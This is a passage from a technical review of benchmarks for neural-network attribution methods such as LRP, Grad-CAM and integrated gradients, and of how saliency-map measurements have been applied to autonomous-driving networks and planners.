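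The table gives the averages for correctly answered questions. It has eleven rows for ten methods because Excitation Backprop has its own row, although it is LRP with a rule that counts only positive contributions in every layer. Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet discard negative gradients on the way back through the network, but Deconvnet ignores whether each unit was active. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. VarGrad replaces SmoothGrad's average with a variance.

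| Method | Target, share | Target, rank accuracy | Large target, share | Large target, rank accuracy | All objects, share | All objects, rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
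| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
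| Chance level | 0.03 | 0.03 | over 0.06 | over 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

LRP is clearly the best at finding the target. Even Grad-CAM's share of attribution on the target is more than three times what chance would give, so its maps contain some information about the answer.

Dividing the target's share of the attribution by the share for all objects shows roughly how well each method separates the target from the other objects, ignoring the background. The result is about 89 per cent for LRP, 74 per cent for the plain gradient, 73 per cent for integrated gradients and 28 per cent for Grad-CAM. An even spread over the objects would give 16 per cent. The plain gradient therefore separates the target from other objects about as well as integrated gradients. The target's share of its total attribution is lower because a third of that total falls on the background.

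Grad-CAM has two disadvantages in this network. Four convolutional layers reduce the picture from 128 pixels across to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the average small target covers only 189. The convolutional layers also never receive the question, which enters later, when the network compares pairs of grid positions, so the feature maps are the same for every question about a picture. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole picture, so it can't favour one position over another when both contain the same features.

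When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of more than 1,000 pixels, every method's share rose and the ranking changed. The plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.82, overtaking guided backpropagation. Part of the rise comes from the higher chance level. The restriction also removes many large objects that are partly hidden behind others, which makes the remaining questions easier for the network.

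The share also depends on the network's confidence. When the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's share was 0.90. A share below 1 may therefore reflect an uncertain network's use of more than one object rather than an error in the method.

Some individual maps are far worse than their method's average. The network correctly answered "metal" when asked about the material of a large ball, and LRP put 98 per cent of its attribution on the ball. SmoothGrad put 3 per cent there, despite its average of 0.60.

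The benchmark also has 100,000 complex questions, which may compare two objects or describe where one is relative to another. It's harder to say which objects matter for these questions, so Arras and colleagues made several masks. On the narrowest, which covers only the objects that the question singles out, LRP had a share of 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.67. On a wider mask, which covers every object selected at any step in working out the answer, the shares were 0.91 and 0.87. The order of the methods stayed largely the same.

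### The figures assume the best settings

The table shows each method with the version and pooling rule that scored best on the single-object mask. With nearly 40,000 questions, these settings are unlikely to have scored best by chance. But a study without such a mask can't choose settings this way, so the same method may produce much worse maps.

The results for integrated gradients depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, which the method's inventors chose, 0.27 of the attribution fell on the target object, less than with the plain gradient. With a grey baseline, 0.71 fell on the target and 0.97 on all objects combined. The background in these pictures nearly matches the grey baseline, which probably explains much of the 0.97. The match can't explain why the attribution fell on the right object, because the other objects differ from the baseline too.

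SmoothGrad and VarGrad lost at least 0.10 of their share with the noise levels and sample sizes recommended in the SmoothGrad paper. LRP did very poorly when its basic rule was used in every layer. The version of LRP that ranked first in the table uses a positive-only rule and a special rule for the input layer, so its rank is weak evidence about a map labelled just "LRP".

### Grids of photographs

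Tiling several real photographs into one image can also provide a known answer. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced this test, called the **grid pointing game**. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) applied it to standard ImageNet classifiers and added stricter versions.

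One test arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified on their own with at least 99 per cent confidence. It then measured the share of positive attribution for one class's score that fell in the matching cell. All the cells are the same size, which avoids the problem of comparing categories of different sizes. A uniform map scores 0.25 for each cell, so lift is always four times the share.

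The network still takes the whole grid as input. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, fur in one cell can raise the score for the breed in the other. A method that attributes part of that score to the fur may then be correct.

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues changed the network in a test they call **DiFull**. They ran the photograph in each cell through the convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own classifier, so that pixels in one cell could not affect the class score of another. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. A method that marks every sign of the class, whether or not the output depends on it, will highlight both corners.

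Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull. This is partly guaranteed, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, although only one could have affected the model's output. It averages each feature map's gradient over the whole grid, so the connected corner's gradient gives weight to the same features in the disconnected corner. Rao and colleagues treat the test as a minimum requirement, since it doesn't check where the attribution falls within the right cell.

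### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of a network from the final convolutional layer to the output, while gradient methods usually have the harder task of explaining the whole network, back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer.

On the ordinary grid test, all the gradient-based methods except LRP did poorly at the input, where their positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. At the final layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the input of one network, VGG19, its median score was below that of a uniform map. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from being applied at the final layer rather than from the method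 itself.

In some networks, we can derive the agreement at the final layer. A ResNet averages each final feature map over its *n* positions and adds up the averages with one weight per map. If *A<sub>p</sub><sup>k</sup>* is the value of feature map *k* at position *p*, the class score (leaving out a constant) is

$$f = \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_p A_p^k$$

The gradient for map *k* is *w<sub>k</sub>*/*n* at every position, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. Gradient times input gives position *p* the score

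$$R_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k A_p^k$$

Grad-CAM gives the same map once we set the negative values to zero, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero at that layer. The methods give different maps when a feature's effect depends on its position, as it does in DiFull and in the CLEVR-XAI network.

Blurring can also make up much of the difference. Rao and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to the integrated gradients maps at the input of VGG19. With their widest blur, 257 pixels across on a 448 by 448 image, the maps matched the right cell better than Grad-CAM's did at the final layer. A wide blur cancels the noisy positive and negative scores and leaves their net effect, but it makes the map too coarse to separate a traffic sign from the wall behind it. For gradient times input, blurring worked in a VGG19 without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values between layers,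 but not in a VGG19 that used it.

### Why LRP scores so well

LRP did well at every layer, but the result depended on a setting called γ. This setting gives extra weight to positive contributions when a layer passes relevance to the layer below.

| γ | Relevance of the +3 unit | Relevance of the −2 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Rao and colleagues found that LRP placed its attribution poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, especially at the input, but well throughout the network at higher values. Their explanation is that positive-only rules preserve the signs found at the last layer, where even simple methods place attribution in the right cell. The accuracy of the input map then comes mostly from the last layer. The map also leaves out the negative contributions from the layers in between, which are part of how the network computed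 its answer.

Another weakness of the positive-only rule is that it depends on how a network's layers are written. Two networks can compute the same output from every image and still get different LRP maps. Rao and colleagues showed that a network can be rewritten so that the rule gives high attribution to pixels with no influence on the output. A high score on one network therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another, though this result doesn't show that LRP does this in ordinary networks.

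### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares two networks on the same picture. Its dataset, BAM, consists of objects from one set of photographs pasted into scenes from another. One network learns to name the object and the other the scene. A pasted dog should matter more to the object network, so it should receive a larger share of that network's attribution.

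The design removes several of the difficulties with road and sky. The dog has the same size, position, brightness and edges for both networks, so none of these can explain a difference between their maps. A method that only highlights outlines gives the dog the same score for both networks, so it fails the test. Yang and Kim found that some popular methods were more prone than others to mark unimportant features as important.

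BAM establishes only which of two networks should rely more on the dog, since nobody knows how much more. That is still useful for describing models, because many studies of driving networks also test whether one network relies on a category more than another.

### Outlines drawn by radiologists

In medical images, experts can mark where a disease is visible. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used IoU and a version of the pointing game to score seven attribution methods and other radiologists against radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

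A coarse grid would produce this pattern, and size has the same effect in CLEVR-XAI, where Grad-CAM's share rises from 0.09 to 0.29 on large targets. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, as did the methods in CLEVR-XAI. However, IoU penalises maps that cover only the part of an abnormality that the network used.

The outlines show where the disease is, but the network may recognise the disease by something outside them, in which case an accurate map gets a low score. The comparison with radiologists shows whether a doctor could use the map to find the abnormality, but not how much of the shortfall comes from the attribution method and how much from the network.

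Grad-CAM ranked first on the X-ray networks and last in CLEVR-XAI, probably in part because the networks differed. The X-ray networks were ordinary image classifiers, in which averaging the gradient over positions does little harm.

### Networks that label every pixel

A segmentation network produces an output for each pixel, so researchers have to reduce these outputs to one number before they can explain them. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) used the average probability of a class inside that class's mask. They compared four explanation methods on three networks. They had no images with a known answer, so they covered the pixels with the highest attribution in each map and measured how far the probability fell.

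No single method did best on every test. When the highest-ranked pixels inside the mask were covered, the model's score fell most for a method that covers one grid square at a time. When the highest-ranked pixels were restored to a blank picture, a version of Grad-CAM did best. A related method that keeps the gradient at each position was the fastest, and its maps changed least under noise and blur.

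The covering method has a built-in advantage in the first test, because it makes its map by measuring the same fall in probability. The benchmark also penalises a method if covering its top pixels outside the mask changes the output, even though such a change means the network uses those pixels. If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, a method that correctly finds the water gets a worse score.

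*XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares six methods related to Grad-CAM on a network that outlines buildings. The network found 94 per cent of the building pixels in the original pictures, 49 per cent when the researchers removed the pixels that Score-CAM highlighted, and 75 per cent when they kept only those pixels. Score-CAM did best on both tests. However, both tests favour maps that highlight more of the picture, so a fair comparison has to account for the size of each highlighted area.

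Masking the pictures to leave only the highlighted pixels also raised the share of background that the network labelled as building, from 1.4 per cent to between 40 and 73 per cent, depending on the method. So when the network still labels a building pixel correctly, it's hard to tell whether this reflects the evidence left in the picture or a general tendency to label everything as building.

### Why the ranking changes with the score

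Trędowicz and colleagues scored video attribution methods in three ways on 300 clips of people handling objects, using the boxes around hands and objects as masks. Their method, READ, computes how much each patch of each frame contributed to the internal state passed to the classifier.

| Method | Pointing game | IoU | Attribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
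| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Fixed peak at the centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | not given |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

MambaLRP scores highest on the pointing game and IoU, and READ on attribution share. This held for all three sizes of the network, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of one trained model.

READ's maps are much more concentrated than MambaLRP's. Half of READ's attribution lies in about 60 of a clip's 3,136 patches, compared with about 200 for MambaLRP. READ weakens patches where different parts of the network disagree, which reduces the faint attribution scattered over the background. That probably raises the share of its attribution that falls in the correct region, but it doesn't help in the pointing game if the highest patch is in the wrong place.

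The IoU score uses the top quarter of the patches, or 784 in each clip. Most of these have little attribution in a READ map, so their order greatly affects IoU but hardly affects the share. IoU also has a narrow range. The boxes cover about half the picture, as the share for random scores shows, so a quarter of the patches can't have an IoU much above 0.5.

The reversal is even clearer on CLEVR-XAI. On the all-objects mask, SmoothGrad's share is 0.73 and Grad-CAM's is 0.32, but Grad-CAM has the higher rank accuracy, at 0.39 against 0.34. SmoothGrad's strongest pixels mostly lie on objects. But rank accuracy is the fraction of the top K pixels that lie on objects, where K is the number of object pixels, about 2,650 on average, and beyond the strongest pixels SmoothGrad's ranking is little better than chance. Grad-CAM produces broad patches that overlap the objects more evenly.

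Part of that reversal comes from tuning. Arras and colleagues squared SmoothGrad's gradients when measuring the share but not when measuring rank accuracy, because each choice gave the better result on that measure. Squaring raises the share when the strongest pixels are on an object.

Trędowicz and colleagues also used instructional videos in which annotators had marked when each step begins and ends. READ led on all three scores for these videos. On the middle-sized network, it put 60 per cent of its positive attribution inside the marked step, compared with 55 per cent for MambaLRP and 50 per cent for random attribution. Layer-CAM put 34 per cent there, less than random, presumably because it often favours the first frame.

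Some tests disagree because they measure different things. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, although guided backpropagation ranked above Grad-CAM in CLEVR-XAI. A map can depend on the weights and still miss the object, or land on the object for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

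For a study that reports attribution shares, the most relevant test of an explanation method is the share of attribution it places in the region known to be correct, computed with the same pooling rule. The pointing game checks only whether a method's highest pixel falls in the right place, so it doesn't measure how the method divides the remaining attribution between categories such as road and sky.

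### Do the results apply to deployed networks?

The main objection to these tests is that the networks and pictures are artificial. The CLEVR-XAI network has four small convolutional layers and processes pictures of coloured shapes on a grey surface. A driving network processes cluttered street scenes and may combine weak evidence from many places. A method could do well when all the evidence lies in one compact object but badly when it is spread out.

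Arras and colleagues reply that their network uses common components, and that realistic lighting and overlapping objects keep the task from being trivial. They accept that some problems might appear only in much deeper networks. The grid tests are less open to this objection, because Rao and colleagues used seven standard classifiers, including one with 152 layers, and found similar trends in all of them. Disconnecting the cells is itself artificial, so they also ran DiPart, a version that leaves the convolutional layers intact and lets some information cross between neighbouring cells. Its results were close to DiFull's.

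Both groups found that LRP with positive-only rules did best, which is reasonable evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one dataset. But they tested only convolutional networks, and Rao and colleagues left vision transformers, which many newer systems use, to later work. Grad-CAM performed very differently in CLEVR-XAI and on chest X-rays, so a ranking from one type of network may not hold for another.

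Grad-CAM fails on DiFull because it averages gradients over positions, and the same averaging can cause errors in a steering network. Suppose one feature map responds to lane lines. A stronger response on the left of the picture turns the wheel to the right, and an equally strong response on the right turns it to the left. The two gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map no weight and the lane lines disappear from the saliency map. Gradient times input at the same layer keeps both lines, with opposite signs.

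A closer test for a steering network would keep its architecture, image size and preprocessing, but retrain it on simulated road images in which a coloured marker alone determines the correct steering angle. The share of attribution that falls on the marker would then show how well each method works in that kind of network. The retrained weights would still differ from those of the deployed network, which may have learned to use the whole scene.

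## What have such measurements shown about driving networks?

Most studies of driving networks accept the attribution map without checking its accuracy, and few correct for a category's size or position in the image.

### Does a faint map mean that a network learned little?

In *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, Chalom uses the name GradSUM for the profiles made from Grad-CAM and segmentation maps. The six steering networks take a front-camera image as input, as PilotNet does. Two are deliberately simple and serve as controls.

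Chalom concludes that three of the six networks learned meaningful contextual information and that the other three learned nothing meaningful. The overall activation percentages of the two simple networks were close to zero. Chalom takes this as a sign that they had learned too little, or had fitted features that don't help with safe driving. The dissertation's abstract states these conclusions but gives no formula, correction for area or figures for individual categories.

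The percentages probably aren't attribution shares. If the masks cover the whole image, the shares add up to 100 per cent for any map that isn't blank, however little the network has learned. An overall figure near zero more likely measures the map's intensity or extent, and Grad-CAM can produce a faint map for reasons unrelated to learning. It discards regions that push the steering angle in the negative direction, and it can miss lane lines when the effects of the left and right lines cancel.

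The size of the last convolutional grid also affects how bright the map is. In networks that average each final feature map over its positions, the gradient at each position is inversely proportional to the number of positions, so a 20 by 20 grid gives a map 16 times fainter than a 5 by 5 grid with the same weights and feature values. Networks with few layers tend to keep larger grids. Dividing each map by its own maximum would remove this difference, but then a low average would mean only that the map is concentrated in a small area.

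The simple networks' performance is better evidence against them than their maps are. They did well on a subset of the training data and poorly on other data, which suggests overfitting whatever the maps look like. But a network that fits its training data has learned something from the pictures, even if what it learned is useless on other data. To find out whether the faint categories matter, one could run Grad-CAM again with the sign of the angle reversed, then cover those categories and see whether the angle changes.

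### Overlap with the road and with small objects

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) compares two versions of a driving network in the CARLA simulator. The original, TCP, takes one front-camera image, the car's speed and its route, and outputs steering, throttle and brake. The modified version, DTCP, adds a training term that rewards feature maps for responding to different parts of the image.

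The saliency maps come from EigenCam, which projects the features of the image encoder's last layer onto their main directions of variation. Like the method Bojarski and colleagues used for their PilotNet maps, EigenCam doesn't use the steering output. The maps therefore show where the encoder responds, and some of that response may have no effect on the car.

They then thresholded each map and compared the salient region with masks. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over four simulated towns. Coverage is the fraction of the mask that the salient region covers.

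| Category | IoU, TCP | IoU, DTCP | Coverage, TCP | Coverage, DTCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.01–0.02 | 0.30–0.41 | not given | not given |
| Sidewalk | 0.03–0.08 | 0.11–0.21 | not given | not given |
| Road line | 0.00 | 0.01–0.02 | not given | not given |
| Vehicles | 0.01 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.19–0.33 |
| Pedestrians | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.45–0.87 |
| Cyclists | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.12 | 0.07–0.55 |
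| Traffic lights | 0.00–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–0.26 | 0.19–0.70 |

DTCP's score for pedestrians could be close to the highest possible, because pedestrians fill so little of the picture. Its scores therefore do not show that it responds to the road thirty times as much as to pedestrians. *NTR* (2026), which uses segmentation masks to train a driving planner, gives category sizes for its own training images. These work out at about 22 per cent of the picture for road, 9 per cent for vehicles and 0.3 per cent for pedestrians and traffic lights together. If a salient region covers 30 per cent of such a picture and includes every pedestrian and traffic light, its IoU with them is only 0.003/0.30, or 0.01.

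The road's IoU is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. A map that marks the whole picture as salient has an IoU equal to the road's share of the area, which would be 0.37 in Cityscapes. DTCP's scores are about the same, at 0.30 to 0.41. But a randomly placed region covering 30 per cent of the picture would score only about 0.20, so if DTCP's region is that small, it does favour the road. The tables don't report the region's size.

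We can estimate the relative size from the other scores. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report the fraction of the salient region that lies inside the object boxes, which is the region's precision. If *G* is the mask and *S* the salient region, then

$$\frac{|S|}{|G|} = \frac{|G \cap S|/|G|}{|G \cap S|/|S|} = \frac{\text{coverage}}{\text{precision}}$$

In the first town, overall precision was 0.02 for both networks, while coverage was 0.09 for TCP and 0.30 for DTCP. If one image had these average values, DTCP's salient region would be about 3.3 times as large as TCP's, though the ratio could be anywhere from two to six because the precision is rounded. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn interpret the higher coverage as a stronger focus on the objects that matter, but a larger salient region would also raise coverage without a change in focus. For traffic lights in the first two towns, TCP had lower coverage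 but higher precision than DTCP.

They attribute the low IoU and precision partly to the small size of the objects and partly to the network's use of features outside the boxes. Both explanations are reasonable. In their supplementary material, they add that the bright areas often overlap a box only partly, which lowers the scores even when the network has found the right object.

They also correlated the total saliency in each frame with the steering signal. For the control branch, which predicts the steering directly, the correlation was +0.122 in DTCP and −0.223 in TCP. For the branch that plans a path first, it was +0.186 in DTCP and −0.060 in TCP. They take the positive signs as evidence that DTCP attends to cues relevant to driving. But the sign depends on which direction the simulator counts as positive, so reversing that convention would make TCP's correlations positive and DTCP's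 negative. They credit DTCP with about three times the explained variance in the control branch, but their correlations give it 0.30 times as much, since 0.122² is 0.015 and 0.223² is 0.050.

DTCP drove better on a set of test routes, where its driving score rose from 53 to 62 out of 100, although it ran more stop signs. The extra training term changed both the maps and the driving, so one pair of networks can't show that the change in the maps caused the improvement.

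### What a network uses and what is merely nearby

Riders sit on bicycles, so a saliency map that spreads a little beyond a rider will put attribution on the bicycle whether or not the network uses it. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues dealt with this problem in a network that labels street scenes (*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, 2019).

Their method explains the label of one object at a time. It keeps the object's pixels, replaces everything else with a flat colour, and looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the original score for the class. If *R* is the object's mask, *f<sub>c</sub>* the score for class *c* at each pixel, and *x<sub>M</sub>* the picture with only the object and the surroundings selected by *M*, the context map is

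$$M^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_M \;\lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R \circ \max(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0) \rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}$$

The first term penalises a large map, the second penalises any drop in the score inside the object, and λ sets the balance between them. If the object's own pixels are enough, the map is empty.

Hoyer and colleagues tested the method on images where they knew which part of the background was relevant. They placed handwritten digits on backgrounds with different textures in the top and bottom halves, and trained networks on data in which a particular texture always accompanied a particular digit. The networks learned the association, since they did worse on that digit when the textures were random. More than 90 per cent of the context attribution fell in the half with the associated texture. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients,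 the figure was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

They then explained a segmentation network on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. For each class of object, they calculated the share of context attribution that fell in each hand-labelled category. As a baseline for nearness, they calculated the same shares for a band of fixed total area around the objects' outlines. This shows what each category would receive if the network used whatever surrounded the object.

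For riders, the attribution moved away from road, vegetation and buildings and onto the bicycle. For cars, it moved away from buildings and vegetation and fell mainly on road, sidewalk and other cars. For bicycles, it fell more on the sidewalk than on the road. These results are more convincing than a raw share because the band accounts for what is common near each object. But the rider result comes from only 39 images, compared with 249 for cars.

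They also compared correct labels with mistakes. The table shows three of the context categories.

| True class | Network's label | Bicycle | Building | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Rider | Person | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Person | Person | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Person | Rider | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The bicycle's share is high whenever the network's label is "rider", even when that label is wrong. This fits the idea that the network uses a bicycle to tell riders from pedestrians. But these figures have no band to compare with, and pedestrians mistaken for riders may be standing closer to bicycles. The same doubt applies to poles. When the network mislabelled part of a pole as building, 57 per cent of the context attribution was on buildings, compared with 23 per cent when the label was correct, but such mistakes probably happen mostly in front of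 buildings.

One picture partly avoids this difficulty. The network correctly labelled a rider's legs but mislabelled the upper body as a person, and the bicycle was salient only for the legs. The bicycle was equally visible in both cases, although the legs were closer to it.

The map's low resolution also limits these measurements. It has 16 by 32 cells, each covering 64 by 64 pixels of a full Cityscapes picture. Hoyer and colleagues excluded objects under 10,000 pixels from the main analysis because small ones made the counts noisy, but in the comparison of mistakes they accepted regions as small as 625 pixels, less than a sixth of one cell.

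### Where human drivers look

*Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* uses 74 five-minute recordings of eight drivers. Each gaze map has values between 0 and 1 that fall off smoothly around the point of gaze, so the map always includes some of whatever is beside the thing the driver is looking at.

Palazzi and colleagues therefore kept only the pixels above a threshold, measured the proportion of each category among them, and repeated this at higher and higher thresholds. Raising the threshold shrinks the region towards the point of gaze, so a car the driver is looking at fills a growing share of it, while a building in the background drops out.

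The proportions rose for vehicles, people, traffic lights and signs, and road limits. They fell for sky, buildings, trees and sidewalks, whose overlap with the maps the researchers interpret as incidental. The researchers put the road in neither group, but the road and vehicles made up most of what fell inside the maps overall.

This procedure works for attribution maps too, and amounts to computing the top-k share for smaller and smaller *k*. In the invented street scene of 1,000 pixels, it gives these proportions:

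| Keep pixels with more than | Pixels left | Road | Car | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 units | 600 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1.25 units | 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1.75 units | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first row gives each category's share of the image area, so the method includes a baseline for size. Only the car's share rises throughout. The shares for the road and the sky rise at first and then fall to zero, so a study that stopped at 1.25 units would report an upward trend for the sky.

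An upward trend can also come from position. Drivers mostly look towards the road's vanishing point, and more so at higher speeds. Distant vehicles and road edges are near that point in most pictures, while the sky and sidewalks are further out. The average gaze map from the training recordings had a correlation of 0.48 with gaze in new recordings, compared with 0.55 for the best gaze-prediction network that Palazzi and colleagues trained. Much of a driver's gaze can therefore be predicted from position alone, and scoring the average map with the same masks would show how much of each trend comes from position.

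They also compared the ranking of categories in the real gaze maps with the ranking in their network's predicted maps. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 51.11 per cent. Ten categories form 45 pairs, so this means 34 pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 11 were in opposite orders. Road and vehicles ranked highest in both.

Gaze only partly shows what a driver uses, because people also see things they aren't looking directly at. Palazzi and colleagues suggest that drivers often ignore nearby signs and pedestrians because they already noticed them from further away. A steering network whose saliency map highlights a nearby pedestrian could therefore differ from human gaze while still using much the same information a human driver has.

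### Removing objects one at a time

Several recent studies of planners measure objects instead of pixels. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, examined Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model, meaning a network that combines images with language and outputs an action, here a planned path. They took 210 street scenes, used an image editor to replace each object in turn with plausible background, and ran the model again. The model produces several random paths per run, so they averaged these first. An object's score is the mean distance between the average path *p̄* with the object and without it, over *T* future time steps:

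$$AD = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \bar p_t^{\,\text{without}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{with}} \right\rVert_2$$

Cars had the highest score in 37 per cent of the scenes, people in 23 per cent and traffic lights in 20 per cent. These figures partly reflect how common each class is, just as a raw attribution share partly reflects area. With 210 first places among 3,062 edited pictures, an object comes first about 7 per cent of the time on average. Buses came first in 19 per cent of their appearances and trucks in 16 per cent. Traffic lights came first 41 times out of 531, or 8 per cent, which is about average but remarkable for such a small object.

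Larger objects still tend to rank higher after this correction. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second covered 13,932. Large objects in a picture are often close to the car, where they should matter more. But editing a large area also changes more of the picture, which could shift the path by itself. Editing an equally large patch of empty road would help separate the two explanations.

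Chance also has a large effect on the rankings. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and an object's rank differed by 4.7 places on average between its best and worst run. With about 15 objects in a scene, random ranks would differ by about 7. The ranking contains real information, but one run is weak evidence about any particular object, such as the tennis racket that was apparently the most influential object in one scene.

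Removing a red traffic light moved the path by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, counting only lights whose colour a program could detect. The path moved more for red lights, as one would hope from a planner that uses the lights. However, the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so it may rely on different objects in normal use.

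In an earlier study, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores for whole objects are as faithful as scores for pixels. They covered the most important objects according to one explanation and the most important pixels according to another, and compared how much the predicted driving actions changed. They compared the two only where the covered areas were equal, which removes the advantage of covering more of the picture. They concluded that the object scores were more faithful, but they had computed those scores by covering each object's box, so the final test repeated the measurement that produced them.

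Scores for single regions can also provide information about a planner without using categories. Yang and colleagues measured how concentrated their attribution was across the whole six-camera view, within each camera, and between cameras. For three planners, these statistics separated paths that would hit something from paths that wouldn't, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Statistics on the number and arrangement of visible objects scored 0.55 to 0.64. The maps therefore contain information about risk that these object statistics don't, though this link with collisions doesn't show which objects the planner used.

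### Attention on traffic objects and on the sky

Transformer-based planners have attention weights, which determine how much each part of the network draws on each image patch. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) uses these weights to check whether a pretraining step makes a planner attend to traffic objects. Its score is the total attention from the planned waypoints to patches inside all object boxes, divided by the total area of the boxes.

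This is an attention density, so it corrects for the size of the boxes but not for the total attention on the image. If one network sends half its attention to text and another sends almost none, the second can have a higher density on cars without favouring cars over the rest of the scene. Dividing by the average density of the whole image, which gives the lift, would fix this. The pretraining also used boxes to highlight traffic objects, so a higher score on those objects shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the planned path depends more on them.

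A driving network's attention doesn't always fall where a driver would look. The planner in *Discrete-WAM* (2026) attends to lanes, vehicles and traffic signs, but also steadily to the upper part of the image. When the researchers covered the top third of the front image, which they used as a stand-in for the sky, attention moved towards the road scene below. When they kept only the top third, the planner still produced plausible but less accurate paths. The researchers suggest that the sky may provide general context or act as an anchor for attention.

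In Cityscapes the sky covers only 3 per cent of the pixels, so most of the top third of a street picture must show other things, such as buildings, trees and traffic lights. A planner that produces a plausible path from that strip alone may depend on any of these, or on inputs other than the picture. One could test whether it depends on other inputs by giving it a blank image. With a segmentation mask, one could also cover the sky and leave the traffic lights visible.

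### Which results can be compared?

| Subject | Output explained | Map or score | Source of masks | Size correction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSUM's six networks | Steering angle | Grad-CAM | Segmentation maps | Not in the abstract | Two simple networks |
| TCP and DTCP | None | Thresholded EigenCam | Object boxes and CARLA classes | None | TCP |
| Cityscapes segmentation network | Class score inside an object | Grid saliency | Hand-drawn labels | Through the baseline | Band around each object |
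| Human drivers | None | Gaze at rising thresholds | Segmentation network | Through the trend | None for the categories |
| Alpamayo 1 | Planned path | Shift after removing an object | Detector and segmentation network | Number of objects per class | Unedited picture |
| Planner with traffic-object pretraining | Waypoints | Attention | Object boxes | Area of the boxes | Other versions of the network |
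| Discrete-WAM | Planned path | Attention | Top third of the picture | None | Unmasked picture |

Numbers from different rows can't be compared, even when they are close. The road has an IoU of 0.40 with DTCP's salient region in one town, and it receives 0.39 of the context attribution for correctly labelled cars in Cityscapes. The first number measures the overlap between two regions, and the second is the road's share of the attribution that falls outside the car.

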